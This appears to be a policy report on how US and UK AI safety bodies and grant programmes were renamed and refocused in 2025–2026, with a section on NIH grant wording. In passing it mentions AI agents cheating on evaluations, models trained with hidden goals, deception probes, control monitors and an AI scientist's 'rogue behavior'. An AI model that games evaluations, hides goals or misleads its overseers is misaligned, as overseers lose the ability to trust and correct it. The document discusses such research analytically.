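On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order directs every executive agency to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in correspondence, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

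In the AI industry, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. The order applies "Super Intelligence" much more broadly, to everything that existing federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" towards goals that people set, such as a program that recommends films. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). It changes only the name until a new definition replaces the existing one.

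Agencies have mostly complied, though unevenly. Giella found that a State Department page introduced its AI supply chain programme as a Super Intelligence effort, then used "AI" four times further down. The National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic computing research, says on its *Super Intelligence* page that it has invested in "super intelligence research since the early 1960s". The page's "Find funding in SI" link runs a search for "artificial intelligence".

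Outside the executive branch, the order has less force. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to continue using "artificial intelligence". Congressman Ted Lieu said Congress would reserve "super intelligence" for systems at or near that level. The two usages can cause serious confusion. Under the order's definition, Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a ban on superintelligence would include film recommendations, which he doesn't mean to ban.

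CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) within weeks of the order. The letters "AI" in its initials now stand for "Advancing Innovation". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six duties as Lutnick's statement, almost word for word. "SI" has replaced "AI" throughout, and "NIST staff" has replaced mentions of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, though that edit may be unrelated to the order. The list still uses "Department of Defense", which Trump had already renamed the Department of War.

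The table compares the centre's duties under its three names. Unlike the later versions, the first institute had no formal list of duties, so its entries come from short descriptions and the partner agreement. A gap in that column doesn't prove that the institute was barred from working on a subject.

| Duty | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 | CAISSI, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
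| Main purpose | Advance the science of AI safety; address the risks of advanced AI | Serve as industry's contact for testing and research on commercial AI | Same, with "SI" |
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary, with access before and after release | Voluntary | Same |
| What evaluations cover | Capabilities, limitations, risks and impacts | Capabilities, security flaws and "demonstrable" risks to national security | Same, with "SI" |
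| Adversaries' systems | Not mentioned | Compare with American systems; look for backdoors and foreign influence | Same, with "SI" |
| Guidance | Tests and guidelines for safe innovation | Security guidelines and voluntary standards | Same, with "SI" |
| Work abroad | Share methods and align tests with allies | Resist foreign regulation; secure American dominance of standards | Same, with "SI" |
| Bias and discrimination | In the partner agreement until March 2025 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

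The 2025 renaming came with a change of remit, while the 2026 renaming left the written duties unchanged. A federal body can evidently take a new name and keep its duties, which suggests that the changes of 2025 came from a decision about the duties themselves. The comparison is limited, however, because "safety" had already gone by 2026. The second renaming replaced "AI" with "SI", and nobody's research depends on that choice in the way it might depend on "safety". Two months is also too short for gradual change to show.

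### What the centre kept

The centre kept testing models after its name lost the word "safety", and for a while it expanded the testing. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to evaluate models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were still running, though the parties had renegotiated them to reflect Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. The centre therefore had agreements with five companies, up from two in 2024.

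Axios, which had earlier expected the centre to move from safety to acceleration, later acknowledged that it had continued testing. For example, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) evaluated an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking abilities similar to those of a leading American model from four months earlier. The model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop software exploits, and they blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than those of American models. But it seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models.

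A safety researcher would recognise all of this as safety work, at least on misuse. The centre has also written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, which is closer to the British work on models that act against instructions. But its best-known public evaluations are of Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Z.ai. This focus fits the duty to compare American and adversary systems, and it could be an early sign of drift towards the subjects the new remit favours. It could equally be because the centre can publish more easily on a foreign model that anyone can download than on an American one that a company has shared in confidence.

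On 29 May 2026 NIST also renamed the institute's partner body, from the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium to the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) had invited companies, universities and other organisations to collaborate on measurement, and more than 280 joined. NIST asked in that notice for expertise to enable the "development and deployment of safe and trustworthy AI systems", but in the 2026 notice it referred to the "development and deployment of AI-based innovations".

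The six groups within the consortium changed less than that wording suggests. NIST said one would help build tools for assessing the "risks and impacts" of AI, a phrase that had disappeared from the centre's duties a year earlier. Others would draft testing standards, study evaluation methods and design templates for documenting models. NIST also said it was "restarting" the group on chemical and biological security, so that work had stopped at some point and came back under the name without "Safety".

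The group on bias, whose full title is Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, works with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. It aims to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. NIST lists the group's subjects as misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and susceptibility to attack. NIST does not mention discrimination or unequal performance in its description. The group may still study them, but the word "bias" in its title is not enough evidence that it continues the fairness research in the old partner agreement.

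It is nearly impossible to compare the consortium's work before and after its renaming. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that NIST had never published records of the group's meetings, goals or achievements. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* says that much of the earlier work will continue and that activity was due to resume "in earnest" in August 2026. Outsiders may not learn much more in future, because the amended agreement limits members to one approved paragraph when they describe the consortium in public and requires them to send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. The approved paragraph mentions the "innovative and secure" development of AI and leaves out "safe".

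### Money and directors

The centre receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), or about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That figure predates the removal of "safety" from the centre's name. VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium* reported that in January 2024 a bipartisan group of senators had asked for $10 million to establish the institute, when it was still unclear where the money would come from. NIST's total budget at the time was just over $1.6 billion.

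The American institute had little money even when the administration in power wanted an AI Safety Institute, and it still had little after two changes of name. A flat budget covers less of the work each year as companies release more models and the tests become more elaborate. But the funding gap with Britain exists mostly because the British government was willing to spend more from the start.

The centre's leadership did not change sharply until 2026. That April the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director and pushed him out after four days. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes the dismissal to his ties to Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. But the government treated Anthropic inconsistently. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin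 Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) mentions a report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model that only about 40 organisations could access.

Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to announce a permanent director in the following weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

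The vacancy matters more because the centre is small. Raman has all of NIST to run, and the centre has no full-time director to argue for keeping its work when other agencies want a share of it, as they did in June 2026.

### The pause in publication

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before wider release. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of that report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials were increasingly worried that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or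 develop biological weapons. The centre would continue testing internally.

There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret, since attackers could use a detailed account of what a model can do for them. The British institute withholds much of its work on chemistry and biology for the same reason. But security was probably not the only motive. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The Journal called the order a win for the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, one of the officials behind the pause.

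According to a letter that the Office of Senator Budd (2026) sent to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June, the order has the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyber operations. CAISI is not among these agencies. The director of the NSA decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

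This reveals an old weakness in the 2025 duties, which have the centre lead "unclassified" evaluations. The limit would have mattered little while most testing was unclassified. Once officials decided that cyber testing should be secret, much of the centre's most important subject fell outside the evaluations it leads, without anyone having to amend its remit. The duties published that autumn still contain the word "unclassified".

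CAISI released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, more than five weeks after the reported instruction, so the pause was not total at first. Perhaps officials made an exception for a Chinese model, or the instruction covered only some kinds of report. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and by 8 November ABC News was reporting without qualification that the centre no longer published its research. The July assessment is still the news item on the CAISI home page.

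### Closer to the White House

The same ABC News article, an Associated Press report, says officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. An evaluation is useful only if the evaluator is free to say that a model is dangerous. The White House has reasons to prefer good news about American companies, and it had just asked those companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary accord, without explaining how it would monitor them. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that the hope was for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy in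 the public interest.

Others think the arrangement could help. A small office deep inside the Commerce Department is easy to overlook, as the centre found in June. Staff who talk to the White House directly might be heard before the next order divides up their work, and might get more money.

The evidence so far slightly favours the critics. A White House official had helped to stop publication before anyone reported the new arrangement, and there is no sign yet of the extra money. But the centre was never as independent as the criticism implies. It has always belonged to a department whose secretary the president can dismiss at will, and since 2025 its duties have included defending American companies against foreign rules. If the centre published a report criticising a leading American model despite its developer's objections, that would be strong evidence against the critics, but the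 centre can't do so while the pause lasts.

### What the names can explain

Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, argues that the 2025 renaming was more than cosmetic, and the centre's duties did change. But the dates make it unlikely that the new name caused the decline of 2026. The threat to fire the staff came four months before the renaming, and the $10 million figure is older still. Eleven months after the renaming, the centre was signing up more companies for testing. The later setbacks came from a feud with Anthropic and a contest between agencies over who should test dangerous models. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) similarly blames the gutting of agencies, contradictory impulses about regulation, and outside interests.

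The British institute, which also lost "Safety" in 2025, suffered no such decline.

The name may still have mattered in a smaller way. An office with "Safety" in its title might have found it easier to resist the pause, because officials would have had to explain why the public could not see the results of safety tests. But the same administration had been ready to fire most of the staff when the title did contain the word. The press has also largely kept using it. Seventeen months after Lutnick's announcement, the AP's headline still called the body "the US center for AI safety".

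The new vocabulary may have given the centre some protection. When Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let it publish again, he based his argument on American leadership, innovation and competition with China. He did not ask for AI safety in his letter, and he used "unsafe" only once, about Chinese platforms. Budd could make that case for a Center for AI Standards and Innovation without defending the word "safety", which his party's vice president had mocked in Paris.

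## How the wording of a grant call decides which research is funded

Most academic AI researchers encounter the government's vocabulary in grant calls, in which funders describe the research they will pay for, and never deal with a body like the renamed American centre. In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF) offered grants for AI "safety". Britain's AI Security Institute later opened a fund for alignment, research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Then in 2026 NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited universities to work on AI for "national security". Researchers could easily redescribe some projects in the terms of a different call, but other projects fit the terms of only one.

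### From the aim to the award

A call's wording affects research at four stages. The funder states an aim, applicants describe their projects to fit it, reviewers score the fit, and the funder's managers later judge the programme by the same aim. All four are visible in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call that NSF issued with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.

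The NSF programme aimed to design systems with machine-learning parts "in which safety is ensured with high levels of confidence". Every applicant had to write sections headed Components, Rationale, Safety Plan and Validation, and NSF returned without review any proposal that lacked one. Reviewers, usually including three to ten outside experts, scored proposals on those sections and on NSF's standard criteria of scientific merit and benefit to society. NSF would consider the programme a success if developers could explain informally why a system was safe to use in an unpredictable environment and back the explanation with rigorous evidence that the system met a precise specification.

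A project without a Safety Plan never reached a reviewer, however good the science was. But the wording probably excludes more people at an earlier stage, when researchers read the aim, decide it doesn't cover their work and never apply. Unlike a rejected proposal, a decision not to apply leaves no record with the funder, so the funder can't count the projects its wording kept out.

Universities did some of the sorting themselves for AI Forge, the 2026 programme. In *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*, the University of Colorado Boulder's research office asked staff which of the programme's three headings their work supported. It gave them 250 words to describe their achievements, including any directly related work with the defence industry. Someone who studied bias in lending would have had no obvious heading to choose. Later, each university could submit only one abstract per round, on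 one challenge, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the programme's website. That limit gives a research office good reason to pick the team whose work best matches the call's wording.

The British fund could also influence projects after the first selection. According to the call, *The Alignment Project*, shortlisted applicants spent four weeks refining their proposals with a "Research Sponsor". The UK AI Security Institute then pays winners monthly, in arrears, if they submit milestone reports. These steps may produce better research, but they also give the funder several chances to steer a project towards its own idea of the subject.

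### A safety programme that excluded security

NSF planned to spend $20 million on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems over two fiscal years and make about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

NSF was mainly concerned with accidents. Its examples of undesirable behaviour were prediction errors, crashes, unjustified confidence in unfamiliar conditions, and systems that competently achieve objectives nobody intended. It excluded projects that would improve safety only as a by-product of better accuracy, and all research on securing systems against adversaries. Lin and colleagues use intent to distinguish safety from security, and by that rule this was an unusually pure safety programme.

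NSF's first announced awards totalled $10.9 million for 11 projects. Most were about robots, vehicles, power grids or general methods for making learning systems safe. Princeton researchers, for example, planned a monitor that would watch a self-driving car or home robot and intervene when necessary. Only two projects were mainly about generative AI. In one of them, Harvard researchers sought mathematical assurances that systems such as ChatGPT would behave as intended.

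Researchers on the other project, led by UCLA and the University of Illinois, promised to "prevent bias and discrimination" as well as unexpected failures. NSF had not asked for work on bias, but the applicants could include this social harm because NSF had said its list of notions of safety was incomplete and had named criminal justice as a possible setting.

NSF has since archived the call, but that does not by itself show a political cut. NSF had planned only two rounds from the start, and the last deadline was 16 January 2024, a year before Donald Trump returned to office. Evidence of a political cut would have to come from later decisions, for instance if NSF had planned a successor and then dropped it because of the word "safety".

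### The same problems without the word

America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy, recommended that DARPA lead a programme with NSF and the federal standards centre, then called CAISI, to "advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". This recommendation led to the AI Forge programme. *AI Forge*, DARPA's report guiding applicants, quotes the passage and turns it into 15 research challenges, five for each of the three areas.

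Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to work as intended while someone tries to make it fail. DARPA uses "control" more broadly than the British control team does. DARPA's meaning includes both containing a model and training it to follow human intentions, which most researchers would call alignment.

The report uses "security" 22 times, 14 of them in the phrase "national security". It uses "reliable" nine times and never uses "safety", though it uses "unsafe" once, about AI agents misusing software tools. In 2023, NSF's director called safety "paramount to the responsible expansion and evolution of AI". NSF now describes the aim of AI Forge as systems that are reliable, predictable, understandable to their operators and secure.

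Anyone who searched the report for "safety" might conclude that the government had stopped funding the subject. The technical problems tell a different story.

| Problem | NSF, 2023 | DARPA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A capable system pursues the wrong goal | "Competently achieving unintended objectives" | "Goal misgeneralization" |
| A model is too confident in unfamiliar conditions | Unjustified confidence | Models that recognise their limits and ask for help |
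| Testing from outside misses a fault | Reverse-engineering the model's internal logic | Finding which internal mechanisms cause a decision |
| Fixed tests predict real use badly | Tests in realistic but pessimistic conditions | Tests with sudden disruptions and probes for deception |
| A system misbehaves after release | Monitoring for anomalies | Monitoring with automatic correction |

None of these problems requires a human attacker, and neither do most of the ten challenges under interpretability and control. By the rule of intent, then, most of a programme presented as national security is safety research. DARPA also plans for the possibility that an automated AI scientist "exhibits rogue behavior", a risk that was not listed in CAISI's duties.

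Still, the substance changed along with the wording. NSF had excluded attacks on AI systems, which now make up a third of the programme. None of the 15 challenges concerns bias or discrimination. DARPA also wants several of the safeguards to work without reducing a mission's effectiveness, which NSF did not require.

Some AI systems keep learning from new data after release, which lets an enemy corrupt them gradually. DARPA takes the position that the operational benefits of these systems outweigh the risks, and asks for ways to secure them. A team that suspects the armed forces shouldn't use them at all would therefore struggle to get funding to investigate.

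### Who sets the challenges and who can apply

DARPA settled the challenges at a workshop in January 2026. The participants included eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA's account of the workshop does not mention university researchers, though they will do the work. DARPA will revise the challenges every six months, which gives the agencies and companies regular chances to change their minds.

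DARPA expects the companies to contribute models and computing power. In return, it offers them the "brainpower" of leading universities, more credibility in national security, and a chance to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI. There is good reason to consult the companies, since they know their own models best, but they would also be helping to design the tests that their products must later pass.

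DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, proposed several awards a year of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to one year. GovSignals reports a cap of $1.5 million for the first round, including overheads but not computing. NSF's largest grants in 2023 were for the same amount but ran for up to four years. The shorter period suits a team that already has a working method much better than one attempting a mathematical proof that could fail after two years of work.

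Only US universities and military academies can apply. Principal investigators must be American citizens or permanent residents, a rule that NSF's 2023 call did not have. Other foreign researchers may take part with government approval, which requires a written justification and identity documents. This restriction matters because many doctoral students in the field come from abroad.

The intellectual property terms are surprisingly open for a defence programme. Teams should release their results under a permissive open-source licence, preferably Apache 2.0, so that almost anyone can use them. DARPA told universities not to respond if they could not accept a shared arrangement, but in the same request it asked whether they could support classified research and what partnerships they had with defence companies. The first projects must qualify as fundamental research, but those questions suggest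 that DARPA is also considering later work.

Nearly 130 universities responded. In late August 2026 the programme's website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects, and in late October DARPA's programme page mentioned no awards. DARPA's report describes the research the programme invites, but readers can't tell which research it funds until DARPA names the winners.

### A security institute that funds alignment

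The British institute launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025, less than six months after it dropped "safety" from its name. It defined alignment as developing AI systems that operate "according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours". Its two priority questions for applicants were how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security", even when the systems attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them.

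"Collective security" ties the fund to the UK AI Security Institute's new name, but the institute could have written "safety" in both places without changing either question. The call also refers to "safety and security risks from misaligned systems", and the institute's *Grants* page still pairs the two terms.

The fund started with £15 million. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that by the end of its first round the fund had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, or roughly £450,000 each. The total is more than NSF planned to spend on its whole safety programme. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and the projects were in eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, and the Canadian and Australian AI Safety Institutes, so a body named for security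 was pooling money with two that still had "Safety" in their names.

A single grant can carry several of these labels. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, announced that two of its researchers had won alignment grants from the fund. The money came from a security institute through Canada's AI Safety Institute, for projects meant to increase the "trustworthiness and security" of advanced AI.

Universities, charities and companies anywhere could apply, and applicants could be new to the subject. Grants normally ran from £50,000 to £1 million, and some came with computing credits. The funder had "Security" in its name, but that would be hard to guess from the research areas listed in ResearchConnect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*, which include cryptography, computational complexity, cognitive science and the design of benchmarks.

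Government Technology had reported that a second round would open in summer 2026. The institute now says applications are closed and it is unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason, but it may be moving away from alignment, or it may only be busy managing 60 new projects.

### Five proposals, three calls

Suppose five teams apply to all three programmes. The proposals are invented, and the verdicts come from comparing each proposal with the published wording, so a generous reviewer might disagree with some. "New wording" means the team could relabel its proposal and run the same experiments, while "new research" means it would have to change the experiments.

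| Proposal | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | AI Forge | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provably safe surgical robot | Fits | New research | No home |
| Detecting hidden goals in a language model | Fits | New wording | Fits |
| Defending a military image classifier | Excluded | Fits | No home |
| Unequal errors in a benefits system | New wording | No home | No home |
| Chatbot persuasion | New research | New research | New research |

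The surgical team wants to prove that its robot will never cut outside a boundary set by the surgeon. NSF's call is a close match, since it named healthcare as a setting and asked for precise guarantees. For AI Forge, the team could study whether the robot detects when it is uncertain and stops to request help, perhaps in a military field hospital. That work would be useful, but it would not produce the proof. The Alignment Project is also a poor match, because a surgical error does not threaten collective security. Its British reviewers might be interested in a general method for proving properties of learned systems, but they would be funding the mathematics rather than the robot.

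The second team trains a language model to pursue a secret objective, then asks colleagues to discover it from the model's internal workings. Of the proposals, this one adapts most easily to different calls. NSF wanted ways to find unintended objectives by inspecting a model, and would have accepted a measured detection rate as evidence. The British institute wants systems that do not attempt harmful actions, and detecting harmful objectives is a step towards that. For AI Forge, the team would describe its method as an audit tool for "operators" and test it on a task that matters to the armed forces.

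The image classifier identifies vehicles, and the team wants to stop an enemy from fooling it with painted patterns. NSF excluded this research. The team could have proposed to study fog and dust instead, but a defence against bad weather won't necessarily stop someone who is looking for its weaknesses. AI Forge fits the research best, but DARPA says attacks have moved beyond subtle changes to data, so reviewers might prefer a defence against an enemy who keeps adapting. The research falls outside the Alignment Project's two questions because the classifier does what its designers intended until someone attacks it.

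The benefits system checks welfare claims for fraud, and it wrongly flags honest people in one group more often than in another. To satisfy NSF, the team would have to turn fairness into a precise safety property. Let *F*(A) be the share of honest claimants in group A whom the system flags, and *F*(B) the same share in group B. The team could aim to show with 95% confidence that

|*F*(A) − *F*(B)| ≤ 0.01,

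and that this still holds when the mix of claimants changes. The UCLA award suggests that reviewers might have accepted such an argument. Neither of the later programmes offers a similar opening. A biased fraud detector does fail to act as its designers intended, so it fits the British institute's general definition of alignment, but it doesn't fit the priority questions, which concern threats to collective security. Here the exact wording of the questions matters more than the name of the field.

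Another British programme, *Strengthening AI Resilience*, came closer. The UK AI Security Institute announced 20 grants under it, of up to £200,000 each, to protect infrastructure and social systems such as healthcare and financial markets from AI-related risks. The benefits team might have applied by stressing disruption to a public service. But the grants could total at most £4 million, less than a sixth of the alignment fund.

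The persuasion team wants to measure whether chatbots change voters' opinions by making false claims. NSF wanted methods for building safer systems, so the team would have had to add one, such as a filter that detects manipulation, and prove that it works. DARPA worries that fluent but false explanations will make people trust AI too much, so the team could study military operators instead of voters. For the Alignment Project, it could test whether an AI can mislead the person supervising it. In each case the team would use the skills it already has but give up its original question, which is how drift might begin. The British institute studies political persuasion, but its own staff do that work.

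In late 2026, AI Forge is the only one of the table's three programmes that expects new rounds, about every six months. NSF's safety programme has ended and the Alignment Project is closed. The surgical team and the benefits team could still apply to a general programme in computing or robotics. NSF says it invests over $700 million a year in the field it now calls "super intelligence", and the safety programme's planned $10 million a year would be less than 1.5% of that. But in a general programme, both teams would compete with proposals unrelated to preventing harm, and reviewers would not have been told to consider whether the work prevents harm.

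### Neglected problems and military users

DARPA argues in its launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), that many important national security problems remain underexplored because they offer companies no immediate commercial return. On this view, the new framing rescued the research. The Trump administration was unlikely to promote a large safety programme, but it included interpretability and control in its own strategy. DARPA also offers academics access to models and computing that few universities could afford.

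The claim that these challenges are neglected is more convincing for some than for others. A commercial developer has little reason to study how an AI agent should handle files at different levels of secrecy. But AI companies spend money on making models follow human intentions, and OpenAI provided more than a fifth of the Alignment Project's funds. For subjects like this, AI Forge may add money and open publication to work that companies were already doing.

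The opposing view is that the money ties researchers to military users. Of the 13 government sponsors that GovSignals lists, only NSF and CAISI are civilian. The other 11 are military or intelligence bodies, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command. A Governing Council picks the projects and watches the final demonstrations. DARPA wants the research to speed up AI adoption by industry and federal agencies, which is close to the rush into military use that Khlaaf and Myers West feared. Better containment could make each system less dangerous but increase the total danger if commanders respond by deploying many more systems.

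The military tie in AI Forge comes from the people who chose the challenges and will judge the results, not from the word "security". It would have been just as strong if DARPA had called the programme "AI safety for defence". The British fund came from a security institute and asked about collective security, yet it lists no military body among its backers and accepts applicants from any country.

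The open licences allow tools to be used outside national security. If a team builds a good tool for finding hidden goals, a hospital could use it to test a medical chatbot without asking the Pentagon. But AI Forge does not require anyone to check that the tool works in a hospital. The team has 12 months to show the Governing Council that the tool works for national security, and a researcher who wants to study patients next will need another funder.

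## What happened to research when US agencies policed words

The effect of new wording on AI research is hard to measure because projects that researchers decide not to propose leave no record. Other fields have much better records. In 2025, American agencies began searching grants for words connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and some word lists also included environmental terms. Researchers have since compared tens of thousands of grants and papers from before and after the searches began. Their results come from medicine and economics and may not hold for AI, but they show what can happen to a project's funding, description and aims when officials object to its wording.

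### Where the word lists came from

Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee published an early list of 699 words and phrases in October 2024, when their party was in the minority. The staff used a program to tag NSF grants whose descriptions contained any of these terms, out of 32,198 grants in total. They then removed grants that matched only one term, along with others that used a word in a plainly scientific sense, such as the "diversity" of black holes. That left 3,483 grants worth about $2 billion, fewer than half of which the staff had checked individually.

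The filtering was imprecise. ProPublica found that the committee had flagged a $470,000 grant for research on how mint plants evolved and spread between continents, apparently because the application used "diversify" about plants and also contained "female". House Science Committee Democrats (2025) found that most of the grants were flagged for their sections on broader impacts. By law, every NSF proposal must describe how the project will benefit society, and one permitted answer is that it will expand the participation of women. Even so, Michigan Public (2025) reported in February 2025 that NSF staff were using parts of the list to screen thousands of active grants.

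In staff guidance from March 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, told programme officers to review awards before releasing money. If a project did not support DEI activities but contained related language, the officer was to request a new version with "the DEI language removed" (quoted in Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026, *Still funded, no longer counted*). A federal court set the guidance aside in June, but in December NIH introduced a text-analysis tool. According to NOTUS's *NIH Pauses New Funding for Grants That Include ‘Health Equity,’ ‘Structural Racism,’* the agency paused new money for grants containing such terms until staff had reviewed them.

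According to a Nature report cited by *US keywords*, a website that collects the federal lists, the tool looks for 235 terms. An application containing any of them counts as "not clean", and officers must renegotiate it or scrap it. Government Executive (2026) reported that NIH staff had to certify whether documents contained flagged words, although nobody had given them the list. Some compiled their own from terms that had caused trouble before.

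NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, denies that a list of banned words exists. In Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Characterizing Coerced Word Removal from NIH Grants in Fiscal Year 2026*, Jeremy Berg quotes him telling a programme officer that asking applicants to remove words was "against my orders". Berg had compared the 2024 and 2025 titles of 777 continuing grants. Some changes corrected a typo, but others removed very specific words.

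### How a funded project drops out of the count

NIH reports its spending each year in more than 300 categories, from cancer to minority health, and uses software to assign projects to them. As the Federation of American Scientists explains, the software builds a "fingerprint" of each application, a list of the terms in its title, abstract and specific aims and how often each appears. It then looks for categories whose own lists of terms match the fingerprint. Editing the abstract can therefore move a project out of a category even if the planned research doesn't change.

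Xie and colleagues followed 37,790 awards that continued from the 2024 fiscal year into 2025. They focused on the category for racial and ethnic minority health, which covers research into the distinctive health characteristics of these groups and excludes projects that only break down their data by race. Of the 778 projects whose public summaries had not changed, 773 (99.4%) kept the category, compared with 44 of the 281 (15.7%) whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic population. NIH continued to fund all of these projects, but 110 of them, which received $59.5 million in 2025, were in neither this category nor any of five others related to health equity.

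Xie and colleagues checked whether the projects that lost the category had ever belonged in it. They used records that the 2025 reviews did not govern: who had enrolled in a project's clinical trials, whom the trials' eligibility rules named, and how indexers had classified its published papers. For 125 of the continuing projects that had been in the category and named a minority population, these records contained firm evidence from before 2025 that the research involved that population.

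| What happened to the summary | Projects | Kept the category |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67 | 66 |
| Revised, but still named the population | 38 | 35 |
| No longer named the population | 20 | 3 |

Two reviewers, who did not know which projects had lost the category, judged that all 20 projects in the last row had met its definition in 2024. Reviewers also checked a random sample of 50 of the other projects that had lost both the name and the category, and found that 42 had met the definition. So the software had correctly placed most of these projects in the category in 2024.

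Xie and colleagues call the result "uncounted science", meaning research that the government still funds but no longer records under its own categories. NIH's published total for minority health fell from $2.6 billion to $1.9 billion in one year, and the annual table doesn't show how much of the fall came from editing. In the awards that Xie and colleagues could analyse, about a fifth of the net fall came from continuing projects that were no longer counted in the category after the name was removed. A much larger sum belonged to awards missing from the 2025 records altogether, so the editing probably exaggerated a real decline.

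### Whether the research changed too

The edits suggest a more serious change than the harmless relabelling implied by the funding figures. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects whose new summaries no longer named the population. In 49, the edit had recast an aim, outcome, intervention or other part of the study that concerned that population. In 20, only the wording had changed, and one summary was completely rewritten. Read on their own, 63 of the 70 new summaries no longer met the definition of minority health research, so the software classified most of the edited text correctly.

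NIH treats these changes as binding. According to the University of Utah's *NIH Reminder*, renegotiated aims, titles and abstracts count as a formal change of scope and become terms of the award. A scientist who agreed to new aims to get the money released but then ran the original study would risk breaking those terms.

Trial records changed less, though the numbers are small. Xie and colleagues looked at trials whose eligibility rules named the population in January 2025. By September 2026, 7 of the 45 trials whose project summaries had dropped the name had also dropped it from their eligibility rules, compared with 5 of the 105 whose summaries were unchanged. Trials whose summaries had dropped the name also ended early slightly more often, 4.5% against 2.5%. Chance could explain either difference. Most of the recent papers the reviewers found reported work done before 2025, so they couldn't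 settle the matter.

It seems likely that some teams relabelled their projects and others narrowed them, but the public record doesn't show how many did each. It doesn't keep the earlier text or the date of an edit, so Xie and colleagues could compare the versions only because they had the 2024 files.

### When officials object to the subject

Xie and colleagues use "word targeting" for editing that selects what to remove based on the text, regardless of the research. The editing was more selective than deleting every match. Summaries that used a listed term only incidentally, as in "a minority of cells", lost it in 2.4% of cases, compared with 40.6% when the term had its listed meaning. But a population's name was more likely to be removed if it shared a sentence with another listed term. The name of a Hispanic population survived in 22.8% of revised summaries when every mention shared a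 sentence with another listed term, and in 43.9% when at least one mention did not. Mentions of students, whom no order had singled out, were also removed more often when they shared a sentence with a listed term.

After Xie and colleagues accounted for such features of the text, knowing whether a project actually studied a population hardly improved their predictions of whether that population's name would remain. They had adequate records to test this for only 332 pairs of awards and populations, so a moderate connection between studying a population and keeping its name is still possible.

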